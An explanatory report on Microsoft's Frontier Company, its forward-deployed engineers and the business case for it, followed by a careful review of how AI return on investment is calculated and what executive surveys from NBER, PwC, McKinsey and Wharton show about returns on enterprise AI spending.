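# Microsoft Frontier Company and the evidence on returns from enterprise AI spending

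## What Microsoft launched and how a return on AI is measured

Microsoft Frontier Company is a unit of Microsoft that places engineers and industry specialists inside customers' organisations to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Judson Althoff, who heads Microsoft's commercial business, announced it in a Microsoft post on 2 July 2026, with an investment of $2.5 billion and a staff of 6,000. GeekWire reported on the day of the launch that businesses across the economy had taken up AI assistants, and that many had found the payoff harder to get than they expected. Althoff presented the unit as a response to customers who wanted measurable outcomes and a return on their spending. It is hard to tell whether they were already getting a return, partly because people use "return" to mean several different things.

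### The launch

Rodrigo Kede Lima is the unit's president. He had led Microsoft Asia for about two years and, before that, the company's enterprise business in the Americas for about a year. He joined Microsoft after more than 20 years at IBM, according to CRN's *Microsoft Puts $2.5B Into New ‘Frontier’ Division To Accelerate Enterprise AI*.

Althoff named four early customers: the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), the farmers' cooperative Land O'Lakes, the consumer-goods maker Unilever and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. He described only the LSEG work in detail. Microsoft's staff helped put AI into Workspace, LSEG's product for looking up financial data and news, so that clients can ask complex questions and get quick answers. Microsoft will also work through consulting and systems-integration firms, including Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC, to reach more customers than 6,000 people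 can serve.

Microsoft had been trying the approach for about a year when it named the unit. In an earnings call on 29 July, Microsoft (2026) said the trial run covered more than 330 projects for 164 customers, or roughly two per customer. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, gave another example of an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps), which helps Novo Nordisk analyse clinical data.

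### Who works there, and whether it is a company

Althoff described the unit's 6,000 staff as "industry and engineering experts". He did not say how many were engineers, industry specialists or sales staff, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them build systems. Some coverage simplified this. The Next Web's *Microsoft launches a $2.5 billion AI deployment business with 6,000 engineers* (2026) calls them all engineers in its headline, and Fortune's *Microsoft’s next big bet isn’t on a model* (Estrada and Herrera, 2026) describes them as "so-called forward-deployed engineers, or industry experts". *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’* (Foley, 2026), from the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, also counts salespeople among them.

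A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the unit's 6,000 staff came mainly from existing engineering and forward-deployed teams, and that the unit would grow through internal moves and outside hiring. Foley's sources told her that it looked like a make-over of Microsoft's consulting services and its programme of cloud solution architects. Much of the launch therefore regrouped people who were already doing similar work, so it did not add 6,000 people to the number helping customers with AI.

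The other simplification, which comes from the unit's name, is MarketScale's description of it as a separate legal entity. Microsoft's spokesperson called it "a purpose-built company with its own leadership and financial accountability" but would not call it a separate legal entity, and GeekWire stated that it is not one. Foley wrote that it is neither a spin-off nor a separate company. GeekWire had asked Microsoft and Foley had sources there, so their account is better supported.

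Outsiders can see little of the unit's results. Since changing its reporting in September 2026, Microsoft has published a revenue line named "Frontier and support services" within a very large segment called Agents and Infra, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting*. The line combines the new unit's revenue with revenue from ordinary technical support.

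Microsoft would not tell GeekWire whether the $2.5 billion was new spending or came out of existing budgets, or over what period it would be spent. Nadella repeated the figure of 6,000 people in his prepared remarks in July but left out the sum, and he did not mention it in his remarks on 28 October either (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The period matters because $2.5 billion spent in one year is about $417,000 for each of the 6,000 people. Spread over three years, it is about $139,000 per person per year, which would probably not cover the pay and overheads of an experienced engineer in the United States. For comparison, Microsoft's existing enterprise and partner services brought in about $2.1 billion in the March quarter (Quartz, 2026).

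### Forward-deployed engineering

The unit uses forward-deployed engineering (FDE), in which a supplier places its own technical staff inside a customer's organisation to build and run systems there. Suppliers more often sell the software, perhaps train some users, and leave. Forward-deployed engineers stay to find places where AI could help, connect it to the customer's data and rules, and keep it working. GeekWire credits Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with pioneering the approach two decades ago, and Estrada and Herrera credit it with making the approach popular. The case for using FDE with AI is that a general model comes without information about how a particular insurer handles a claim. Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs, which has invested in a similar venture with the AI developer Anthropic, told CNBC that having the model alone "doesn't change your workflows".

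Althoff wrote that his unit "goes beyond" forward-deployed engineering (FDE). CRN lists the additions as industry expertise, help with managing change, and a continuous loop linking the model's output to the customer's workflows and performance indicators. Since forward-deployed engineers already operate the systems they build, this seems more like a larger, better-staffed version of FDE than a different method. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced similar programmes in the weeks before.

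### Return on investment and payback

Return on investment (ROI) is benefits minus costs, divided by costs, over a stated period:

ROI = (benefits − costs) ÷ costs

The payback period is the time until a project's net benefits equal what it cost to set up. If benefits and running costs are steady from year to year, it is a single division:

Payback period in years = set-up cost ÷ (yearly benefits − yearly running costs)

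If they are not steady, one adds up the net benefits month by month until the total reaches the set-up cost.

A hypothetical project costs $1 million to set up and $400,000 a year to run, and brings in benefits of $900,000 a year. After one year the customer has spent $1.4 million and gained $900,000, so the ROI is −36%. After three years it has spent $2.2 million and gained $2.7 million, an ROI of 23%. After five years the ROI is 50%. The payback period is two years, when the ROI reaches zero. The annual running costs and benefits stay the same throughout, so the same project can accurately be reported as a loss or a gain depending on when the ROI is calculated.

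This is why a ratio alone gives readers little information. Technology Record's *Microsoft launches Cloud and AI Frontier Week* reports that a speaker at a Microsoft event for business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa cited research by the market-research firm IDC that put the return at $3.70 for every dollar of AI spending. The ROI is 270% if the $3.70 is the whole benefit, or 370% if it is what remains after subtracting the dollar spent. Either return would be very high over one year but much less impressive over ten.

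The return on a project also depends on whether it is measured for Microsoft or for the customer. Lane Shelton, Foley's colleague at Directions on Microsoft, told her that Microsoft treats free deployment as the cost of winning a customer and the metered use of its services afterwards as the payback. If so, Microsoft can earn a good return from a project on which the customer loses money, because what the customer pays for those services is revenue for Microsoft.

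### From adoption to profit

Claims about what AI has done for a business usually concern one of four things:

- Adoption: how many people or firms have a tool and use it.
- Time saved: how much less time a task takes with the tool than without it.
- Output: how much finished work of acceptable quality comes out, such as claims settled or patients seen.
- Profit: revenue minus all costs. For a public body, which makes no profit, the equivalent is a lower cost for the same service or a better service for the same money.

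The hope is that each leads to the next. Each can also rise while the next stays where it was.

Adoption is the easiest measure to count, and the one suppliers report most. In July Microsoft had more than 30 million paid seats (individual user licences) for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. A paid seat is revenue to Microsoft and a cost to the customer, whether or not anyone uses it. Microsoft also tracks use, and treats a customer as a heavy user once more than 80% of its people are active in a month, but using Copilot once in the month is normally enough to count as active. Even daily use may not save time, because the user has to write the request, check the answer and sometimes redo the job by hand.

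Even if AI saves employees time, it may not save their employer money. Nadella told investors that the English health service, NHS England, was giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial in which it saved them an average of 43 minutes a day. That would be about 360,000 hours every working day, but multiplying those hours by an hourly wage doesn't give the financial return, because the NHS still pays the same salaries. It benefits financially only if people get more done in the time saved, or if managers cut overtime and agency staff. If the 43 minutes are scattered through the day, they may not be enough to fit in another appointment, and a clinician with a free half hour still needs a room and perhaps a nurse. Staff will use some of the time to do the same work more carefully, or to go home when their shift ends. These are real gains (Nadella also cited a study in which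 AI that takes notes during consultations reduced burnout by 21%), but they affect the accounts only indirectly, for example through fewer resignations.

More output does not necessarily mean more profit. On GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, agents were opening more than a third of all pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by October 2026, and the number they opened had grown sixfold in six months, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Somebody has to review each change, and then a customer has to want what it adds. If nobody pays more for the extra features, the firm has just spent more to get more software. If all competitors have the same tools, they may pass the savings on as lower prices, which helps buyers but leaves margins unchanged. The AI bill also grows with use, now that Microsoft is moving several products from a flat price per seat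 to a price per seat plus a usage charge.

The customer comments that Microsoft published on the unit's web page reach different points in this chain. A manager at Biologics by McKesson, a specialty pharmacy business, says its nurses expect a new agent for appealing against refused insurance claims to cut the work from hours to minutes, which is a forecast of time saved. Pete Cherecwich, chief operating officer of the bank Northern Trust, comes closest to profit when he says "speed to revenue is much faster", but he gives no figure. Projects like LSEG's can raise revenue without first saving staff time, because the AI is part of a product that clients pay for.

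### Baseline, comparison and cost

To calculate an ROI from any of these figures, a firm needs a baseline, which is the same measurement taken before the system arrived. If nobody recorded how long an appeal took before then, the time saved has to be estimated from memory, and people are poor at remembering how long routine work took them.

The firm needs a comparison as well as a baseline, because results also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Demand may pick up, a slow department may get a better manager, or the firm may retire an old computer system. The comparison should be with similar teams working without the tool over the same months. The choice of comparison can produce most of a result. Microsoft cites an IDC study in which "Frontier" organisations, those furthest ahead with AI, saw three times the ROI of slow adopters. But firms that adopt AI quickly probably differ from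 slow ones in other ways, such as having tidier data, more money to invest and managers who are good at introducing new systems. They might have earned more from any technology. The threefold difference combines the effect of AI with the effect of these other advantages, so a slow adopter cannot assume that buying more AI would triple its return.

Pilots, which are limited trials before a system enters ordinary use, are a natural place to collect both the baseline and the comparison. Microsoft's slogan for the unit is "No pilots. Scale from day one." The complaint behind it is reasonable, since a pilot that never leads to anything costs money and brings no return. A customer that skips the pilot can still measure the effect by first recording how work is done without the system, then introducing it in some offices a few months later than in others. The customer has to plan this before the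 engineers arrive, because once every office has the system, there are no offices without it to compare against.

The costs of enterprise AI go beyond licences and metered use. A full count also includes cleaning up data, connecting old systems, security reviews, training, and the hours employees spend checking what the AI produces. It should include failed projects too, because a firm that tries ten systems and reports the ROI of only the two that worked overstates its return. With forward-deployed engineers, some of the cost comes late. A system built by Microsoft's staff will naturally run on Microsoft's cloud, and GeekWire pointed out that this can make it very hard to leave, even for a customer who is free to swap one AI model for another. First-year calculations leave out the cost of this dependence, and the customer learns how large it is when the contract comes up for renewal.

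## The business case Judson Althoff made

Althoff argued for the new unit on 2 July in the launch post and in two television interviews. His main claims were that engineers who know a customer's industry can turn AI into results the customer can measure, that they can guide the customer to the right model at the right price, and that what they learn on site will improve Microsoft's own products. Much of this predated the unit. He had already explained what he thought was going wrong at customers and set out the cost argument in a post of 16 June. The launch post also echoed an essay Nadella had published that month.

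### Why returns had been hard to get

In CRN's *Microsoft Commercial CEO On Biggest 2026 AI Investments And Partner Plans*, Althoff gave four reasons why some organisations had struggled to get a return on AI. Their business and IT staff often had different goals. Their developers had to fix poor data before AI could produce anything useful. Governance rules kept AI out of many of the projects where it would have made the most difference. And they experimented too much, with what he called "too many random acts of innovation". Engineers working inside a company can help with the first two problems by talking to both departments and cleaning the data. They can do less about governance rules, and only senior managers can cut back the experiments.

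By July, Althoff was writing in Microsoft's launch post that customers had moved "well beyond experimentation" and were concentrating on outcomes and returns. On the same day, he described them to CNBC as unsure about very basic things, such as whether they "snap to one model from OpenAI or one model from Anthropic" or use a family of models (Tolomia, 2026, *Microsoft is deploying 6,000 engineers for customers to accelerate AI adoption*). He also asked whether customers should start from the technology and how they should look at their existing operations.

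In Bloomberg Technology's *Microsoft Shifts Strategy on Enterprise AI* (2026), the presenter Ed Ludlow asked Althoff whether it was fair to say that companies just hadn't worked out what to do with AI. Althoff replied that AI "has to serve the business", and that the unit was less about sending in PhDs to push adoption than about combining industry expertise, change management and AI engineering. He didn't answer the question directly, but his reply leans towards yes, because a customer that already knew which parts of its business to change would have less need of outsiders to work it out.

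Both descriptions can be true of the same company. A bank that has bought 20,000 licences and put dozens of agents into daily use is past experimenting, but it may not have decided which model to build on or which processes to redesign. They can also be true of different companies. Althoff said in CRN's *Microsoft Commercial CEO Judson Althoff’s AI Mantra* that customers varied widely in how they were adopting AI, and that skills explained a lot of the variation. In August Microsoft was still describing the teams "pulling ahead" as those that had stopped running AI as a string of one-off pilots, which implies that plenty of others hadn't. So "beyond experimentation" is probably a fair description of how much AI many customers were using, but it isn't evidence that they were using it well.

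Microsoft itself had this problem. In November 2025 Althoff had his staff switch on Agent 365, the company's tool for monitoring agents, across Microsoft's own systems. They found 500,000 agents producing 65,000 responses a day, he told CRN. Althoff concluded that customers would need help managing so many agents. Each agent averaged about one response every eight days, which suggests that most of them were doing very little.

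Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, was harsher. According to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026), he said on CNBC the day before the launch that chief executives were privately telling him they got "no value" from enterprise AI tools. Karp sells a competing service and was passing on private conversations, so his account is weak evidence of how common the complaint was. It does show that two rival suppliers were using customers' disappointment as a sales argument in the same week.

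### Nadella's learning loop

Nadella published his essay, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", on his personal blog on 14 June. In the text that Climateer Invest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reposted, he argues that earlier digital systems made people more capable, while AI for the first time allows "a real cognitive loop between people and digital systems". According to the Free Press Journal, he wants every company to build both human capital and token capital, each of which should make the other grow. Human capital is the knowledge, judgement and relationships of a company's people. Token capital is roughly the AI capability it builds and owns, a token being the unit of text in which AI models process and bill their work. Lockwood quotes a passage in which Nadella writes that a company can hand over a task or even a whole job to AI, but "you can never offload your learning".

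The loop is a routine for testing and correcting. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said he wanted to build a "multi-tenant learning system" that gives every company its own "hill-climbing machine". Multi-tenant software serves many customers from one shared system while keeping their data separate. Hill climbing means making small changes and keeping only those that improve a score.

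Suppose an insurer uses an agent to draft decisions on claims. Claims handlers correct the drafts, and the insurer saves the corrected cases as a test set. Its engineers then change the agent's instructions, data or model, rerun the test set, and keep the change if more drafts are correct. After a year the insurer owns a large collection of tests that reflect how its best handlers judge claims, and it can run them on whichever model it buys next.

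Althoff described a similar loop in terms of Microsoft's product range. He said a customer needs an "intelligence platform" for what he calls its IQ (its data, expertise, workflows and ways of making decisions) and a "trust platform" to monitor, secure and govern its AI and assess the return. The unit's engineers build the loop between the two. He doesn't want customers to tie the loop to one model because the best model keeps changing. He told CRN that an interviewer would have asked him about GPT-5 in November, Gemini 3 a month later and Claude after that, and that no company will rethink its supply chain every time a new model comes out.

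The essay was also aimed at AI developers. Nadella warned of companies "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see", and Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) treated this as a rebuke to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, Ojha pointed out how well the argument suits Microsoft, which owns the software where employees work and where their data and permissions are stored, but added that Nadella is probably right. If models become interchangeable, customers have more reason to pay for the software built on them, which Microsoft sells. In Microsoft's review of its fiscal year, Althoff wrote that the value of AI should go "to the customer, not the model", without mentioning that it could also go to Microsoft.

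The weak point in Althoff's case is the claim that the learning compounds. He wrote that client feedback and user testing at LSEG "steadily improves model quality and scope", but he gave no figures. There is also good reason to doubt that the learning always compounds, because developers keep improving the models themselves. Next year's model may do without any preparation what the insurer spent a year getting this year's model to do. The insurer could still use its tests to check the new model, but much of its other work would have lost its value.

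### Engineers who know the industry

Althoff says projects fail because companies focus on the technology and neglect the business it should serve. Successful companies start with the business and bring in AI, "in that order", he wrote to CRN. So the unit sends a mix of people. Some have spent 20 years in banking or retail, he told Bloomberg Technology, and others know energy or life sciences. They work out which process to change, engineers build AI into it, and the team keeps adjusting the system against the customer's performance indicators. The unit's web page divides the work into four stages: identify, build, scale, and operate and optimise. The unit promises a "measurable business outcome".

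He thinks industry knowledge matters because a team can build a technically good system for the wrong problem. He told CRN that he doesn't give "high odds of success" to people who try to put AI into a consumer-goods company without understanding how it sells and personalises its products. He recommends using ideas from Lean, a management method for cutting waste, to redesign office work before applying AI.

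This advice is sensible, but following it makes the source of a gain hard to identify. A company that simplifies its purchasing process will probably save money even if it never installs the agent. If the unit redesigns the process and installs AI at the same time, a before-and-after comparison will count the savings from both as returns on AI. The customer keeps the saving either way, but the source should matter when it decides whether to spend next year's budget on more AI or more redesign.

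It's also unclear why Microsoft's own people should be better at this than a consulting firm's. In the same interview, Althoff called business process transformation the "lifeblood" of the systems-integration firms Microsoft works with, and said those partners were really the only way Microsoft would achieve what it wanted. If so, the unit's advantage would have to come mostly from its closeness to Microsoft's engineers and products.

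A promise of "measurable" outcomes doesn't guarantee good ones, because a company can measure bad outcomes too. Althoff gave no target or deadline in the launch post or to Bloomberg, and he didn't offer to tie Microsoft's fees to results. Microsoft is paying for an attempt to get customers a return, but the customer still bears the loss if the attempt fails. Althoff announced no commitment to cover such losses, as an underwriter would, although Fortune (2026) wrote that Microsoft was "effectively underwriting the last mile of AI implementation".

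Althoff has been more specific elsewhere. According to the profile accompanying the Bloomberg Technology transcript, he has estimated that AI could save 20 to 30% of operating spending in functions such as finance and engineering. The profile also says that Microsoft has promised its board to maintain its current rate of revenue growth for three years without adding staff. Customers could ask the unit for a similar promise that specifies a quantity, a limit and a period.

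The two figures describe different kinds of gain, and Althoff usually prefers to talk about growth. He complained to CRN that most people say "transformation" when they mean efficiency, and that this leads to talk of job losses. He told Bloomberg that chief executives want most of their employees to work with customers or on new products, and want to automate as much as possible in between. A company can check a cut in costs against its own accounts fairly easily, but extra sales are harder to credit to AI because they also depend on prices, competitors and demand.

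### The right model at the right price

Guidance on models is supposed to improve ROI by lowering the costs. Althoff had laid the ground for this in Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026), where he listed three worries that customers kept raising with him. They wanted to know whether AI would strengthen what made them distinctive or learn from it for its own benefit, whether the returns would last, and how they could see and control what they were spending. For the spending he offered three levers:

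- Model diversity: giving each task to a model with suitable abilities and a suitable price.
- "Your IQ": supplying agents with organised background about the company, so that they don't use up computing power working it out from raw data.
- Financial operations, or FinOps: tracking cloud and AI spending and tying it to business value, using Microsoft's Foundry and Agent 365 products.

Customers need the last of these partly because of how Microsoft now charges. In the same post Althoff announced the worldwide release of Copilot Cowork, which requires a Copilot licence for each user and bills for usage on top. He argued that usage pricing suits agents that work on long jobs, because the cost depends on how much work they do. Usage pricing also shifts the financial risk of heavy use to the customer from the supplier, which bears it under a flat fee.

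In June these levers were products and practices for customers to use themselves, and in July Althoff added people to operate them. He told Bloomberg Technology that knowing how to pick "the right model for the right task" is an important skill. Microsoft's platform has more than 11,000 models, and few customers could compare them all. A team might start with a frontier model, one of the most capable and usually most expensive, and later replace it with an open-source model that it has tuned for the job. The customer then avoids what the machine-made transcript renders as "the cost explosion around token yield". His example for CRN was an agent that deals with out-of-stock goods in a supply chain, which may be running on a frontier model when a tuned open-source one would do. Engineers use the term "model routing" for the general practice of sending each task to the cheapest model that does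 it well enough.

The promise is the same outcome for less money, and the customer has to check that the outcome is the same. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft says the goal is to "reduce the cost of a successful outcome" rather than to use as few tokens as possible, because an agent that takes a wrong turn uses more tokens recovering and may still end up with a worse answer. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per task and fails 5% of the time, a cheaper one costs 40 cents and fails 40% of the time, and each failure takes $5 of an employee's time to repair. Including repairs, the frontier model costs an average of $1.25 per task and the cheaper one $2.40.

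Althoff also promised customers a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the open-source world, as well as specialised models for their industry. He told CRN that they can also connect agents they built on Google's or Amazon's cloud to Copilot and manage them with Agent 365. But Copilot and Agent 365 are Microsoft products, and the engineers who recommend a model work for the company that charges for its use. Customers would benefit from asking these engineers for cases in which they recommended the option that earned Microsoft less.

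### What the customer keeps and what flows back

Ludlow asked whether the unit was a way of selling Microsoft's products or developing them. Althoff spent most of his answer on what the customer would own, then said that if Microsoft had to improve its platform to serve the customer better, "we're going to do that too". He called this the link between forward-deployed engineers and Microsoft's product engineers. Presumably, engineers on site would find shortcomings in the products, the product teams would fix them, and other customers would benefit too. This was the least developed of his three claims, because he put it conditionally and gave no example.

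He was more definite about ownership. He said that when the engagement ends, the customer owns any intellectual property (IP) the engineers have built. The customer also owns the data, the "semantic context" (the record of what the company's data means and how people use it) and the "evaluation thinking", which presumably covers the tests for judging the system's answers. In the launch post he also promised that Microsoft will not use the customer's data, IP or competitive advantage to train models "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them in their industry".

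American Companies describes a growing worry among customers that giving proprietary data to an AI developer might eventually help the developer compete against them, particularly in coding and legal work. Patrick Moorhead, who runs the analyst firm Moor Insights and Strategy, has named this worry as a reason companies want more independence from any single model provider. It also applies to Microsoft, which develops models itself.

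Althoff's two statements are partly compatible. If an engineer at a bank discovers that Microsoft's search tool misreads tables in loan contracts, Microsoft can repair the tool for everyone without taking any of the bank's data. But the same engineer might also learn there that doing the checks on a loan in a different order halves the number of mistakes, and suggest that order to the next bank. A competitor would then have learned something that gave the first bank an advantage, even though no file had left the bank and nobody had trained a model. The unit's main selling point makes this more likely, because people with 20 years in banking are valuable for what they have learned at banks. That is hard to reconcile with the promise that each customer keeps its own intelligence.

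The wording of the training promise also leaves a gap. Read literally, it rules out only training that would make a customer's advantage common property. Althoff may not have intended a loophole, since a launch post is not a contract, but he didn't say who decides which uses of a customer's data would "commoditize" it. It is also unclear when an engagement ends, because the unit's fourth stage is running and improving the system.

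### What would have to be observed

Each claim can be tested, although mostly with records that only Microsoft and its customers hold.

If engineers with industry skills deliver measurable outcomes:

- Customers write down the outcome they want, its current value and the date on which they will measure it before the work starts. Most projects, counting the abandoned ones, have a positive ROI by that date, even with the engineers' time included at full cost.
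- These customers do better than similar ones that bought the same products and relied on a consulting firm or their own staff.
- The gains last after the engineers have moved on.

If the engineers guide customers to the right model at the right price:

- The cost of each successful outcome falls while quality stays the same or improves, with the cost of checking, repairs and switching models included.
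- Useful work grows faster than the customer's total AI bill.
- The engineers sometimes recommend models or designs that bring Microsoft less revenue, and customers can see the comparisons behind the advice.

If work at customers improves Microsoft's products without giving away what belongs to the customers:

- Microsoft can trace particular product changes to problems that its engineers found on site, and companies that never used the unit benefit from those changes.
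- Contracts list what Microsoft may learn from, store and use for training, and independent auditors can check that it keeps to the list.
- A customer that leaves can take its data, context and tests with it and use them with another supplier.

A company's results may improve simply because the models do, so Nadella's loop needs a separate test. Each time a new model comes out, the company can run the same tasks on it with and without all the material it has built up. If learning compounds, the gap between the two scores should grow from one model to the next. If the gap shrinks, the new models can already do much of what the company paid to teach the old ones.

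## What executives report in surveys

Most of the records that would test Microsoft's claims are private, so the public argument about returns on AI relies heavily on surveys of executives. In one survey published in October 2026, 80% of leaders at large American companies said AI was earning a positive return. In another, from the previous winter, about nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity. Both results can be true, because a project can pay for itself and still be too small to affect the whole firm's productivity.

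### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published the paper in February and a revised version in March.

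The researchers used four standing panels of firms, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. The organisers try to make each panel match the mix of firms in its country. In the US and the UK, they recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are, and don't pay them. This is an advantage because impostors can make up as much as 80% of the respondents in paid online surveys of specialised groups, according to research the paper cites. American and British executives in these panels have also been good at predicting their own firms' sales and hiring a year ahead, but that doesn't necessarily mean they can tell how much of their sales came from AI.

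A firm counted as using AI if the executive ticked at least one item on a list that included text generation, image-making, machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A builder that uses a chatbot to draft letters therefore counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI. Under this broad definition, 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. Text generation was the most common use, at 41%. The executives used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at work at all.

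Executives chose one of five answers to describe AI's effect on employment and on productivity (defined as sales per employee): an increase of more than 5%, a smaller increase, no impact, a smaller decrease, or a decrease of more than 5%. Looking back over three years, 89% reported no impact on productivity and more than 90% reported none on employment. Australian executives were the most likely to report a change, but 79% of them still reported no impact on productivity. The average productivity gain across all firms was 0.29% over the three years.

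In the abstract of the paper's first version, Yotzov and colleagues gave a lower figure, writing that "over 80%" of firms reported no impact on either employment or productivity. The other main results are the same in both versions, so the findings probably didn't change. One likely explanation is that the first figure counted only firms that reported no impact on both. If 90% of firms saw no effect on employment and 89% saw none on productivity, between 79% and 89% saw neither, which is consistent with "over 80%", while "nine in ten" fits each question separately. Or they may have replaced a loose description with a more exact one, since 89% is also over 80%.

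Many of these firms hadn't been using AI for long. The three years began around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the British panel, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025. A firm that started in the summer of 2025 had only a few months to notice an effect.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Few firms expect exactly that. No effect is what 60% of them expect, while 25% expect a gain of less than 5% and 12% a gain of more than 5%. To calculate an average, the researchers counted each small gain as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%:

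(0.25 × 2.5%) + (0.12 × 7.5%) ≈ 1.5%

The few firms that expect a loss bring this down to 1.4%. The result depends a lot on using 7.5% for the top answer, which has no upper limit. If the firms that chose that answer expect 15%, the average gain would be about 2.3%.

In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), American executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%. About 3,000 American employees expected a smaller productivity gain of 0.9%, but thought employment at their firms would rise by 0.5%.

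### What finance chiefs perceive and what their figures imply

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between productivity as executives may think of it, as getting more done, and productivity as economists measure it, using sales. It used a survey of nearly 750 American finance executives that same winter. About 600 of them belonged to a panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta.

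The researchers first asked how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed the firm's revenue and its number of employees, and worked out a second figure from the answers:

Implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

For 2025 the executives reported an average gain of 1.8%, but their answers about revenue and employment implied only 0.6%. For 2026 they expected an average gain of 3.0%, while their answers about revenue and employment implied 1.8%.

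Baslandze and colleagues think the likeliest reason for the gap is that revenue takes time to catch up with better work. They point out that in each sector the gain reported for 2025 was about the same as the gain implied for 2026, as if one year's improvements became the next year's sales. This match is suggestive, but the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, who naturally expect the improvements they see to pay off. The same gap would appear if employees saved time that never led to more sales, or if the executives overestimated the improvement. Actual revenue for 2026 will help distinguish these explanations.

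The implied gain in 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. It was higher among firms that had invested in AI, between 0.8% and 1.5% depending on the sector. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected modest growth. Gains were most closely associated with buying AI to develop products or reach customers, and less with buying it to cut costs.

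The median gain for 2025, however, was zero on both measures, and at least three-quarters of the firms had an implied gain of zero or less.

The small amounts these firms spent largely explain this. The median firm had annual revenue of $46 million, spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $35,000 in 2026. If a firm with that revenue spent $35,000 and got benefits worth $105,000, its ROI would be 200%, but the benefits would equal only about 0.2% of its revenue. Its finance chief could reasonably report that AI had not changed sales per employee.

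So the nine-in-ten result is good evidence that AI hadn't changed most firms very much by the end of 2025, but weak evidence that their spending on it was wasted. Small budgets are less likely to explain the lack of change at the companies Microsoft most wants to serve, since about 30% of the large firms in the American sample expected to spend more than $1 million on AI in 2026.

### The surveys businesses quote

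Consulting firms and business schools usually ask more directly about financial results. For its annual survey, PwC (2026) questioned 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories between 30 September and 10 November 2025. Of these, 30% said AI had increased revenue over the previous 12 months and 26% said it had lowered costs. Since 12% reported both, 44% reported at least one benefit and 56% reported neither. AI had raised costs for 22%. A company may have spent more on AI than it gained in revenue, so the 44% figure is not the share of companies with a positive ROI.

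*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Of these, 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), roughly its operating profit. This share was about the same as a year earlier, although organisations were using AI more heavily. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share using agents on a large scale in some part of the business had risen from 27% to 40%.

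Only 6% of respondents said that AI accounted for at least 5% of EBIT and that its impact was "significant", while 80% of those who used AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive. Largely the same people gave these answers during the same five weeks, so the choice of firms or newer models can't explain the difference. Many respondents evidently saw a gain in their own work but none in their employer's profits. Some may not have known about the profits, because more than 400 of those who used AI were middle managers or had no management role.

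McKinsey's survey also gives a reason to be careful with forecasts. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. In 2026, the share expecting a reduction in the following year rose to 39%. Predicting job cuts is different from predicting productivity, but both involve guessing how quickly an organisation will change, and the 2025 respondents overestimated that speed.

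The surveys from the Wharton business school and the consulting firm GBK Collective are the most optimistic. For *Accountable Acceleration*, Korst and Puntoni (2025) surveyed about 800 senior decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees in June and July 2025. About three in four reported positive returns on generative AI. Since 72% said they formally measured the return, many of the others must have been going by impression. Among vice-presidents and more senior executives, 81% thought the return was positive, compared with 69% of middle managers. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025*, Puntoni described the survey as "a way of getting the pulse of senior leadership", which is probably the right way to read it.

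The next edition came out on 13 October 2026. According to Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), 80% of leaders now reported a positive return, but only 28% called it strongly positive. The sample of 1,416 people included junior and mid-level employees for the first time.

That 80% is hard to reconcile with PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (August 2026), which puts the payback period for AI at large firms at five to six years. Few companies had been buying generative AI for even four years by then, so with a payback that long, most projects would still have had a negative ROI. The two surveys covered different firms, so both results could be accurate. But if five to six years is typical, many leaders who report a "positive ROI" must mean something looser, such as that the benefits now exceed the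 running costs, or that they are confident the investment will pay off eventually.

Two surveys from 2025 used stricter measures of success. IBM asked 2,000 chief executives about their AI projects and found that about 25% of the projects had delivered the return they expected. By this measure, a project that was expected to earn 200% and earned 80% counts as a disappointment. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed about 1,250 companies and found that only 5% were getting value from AI on a large scale, while 60% were getting little or none.

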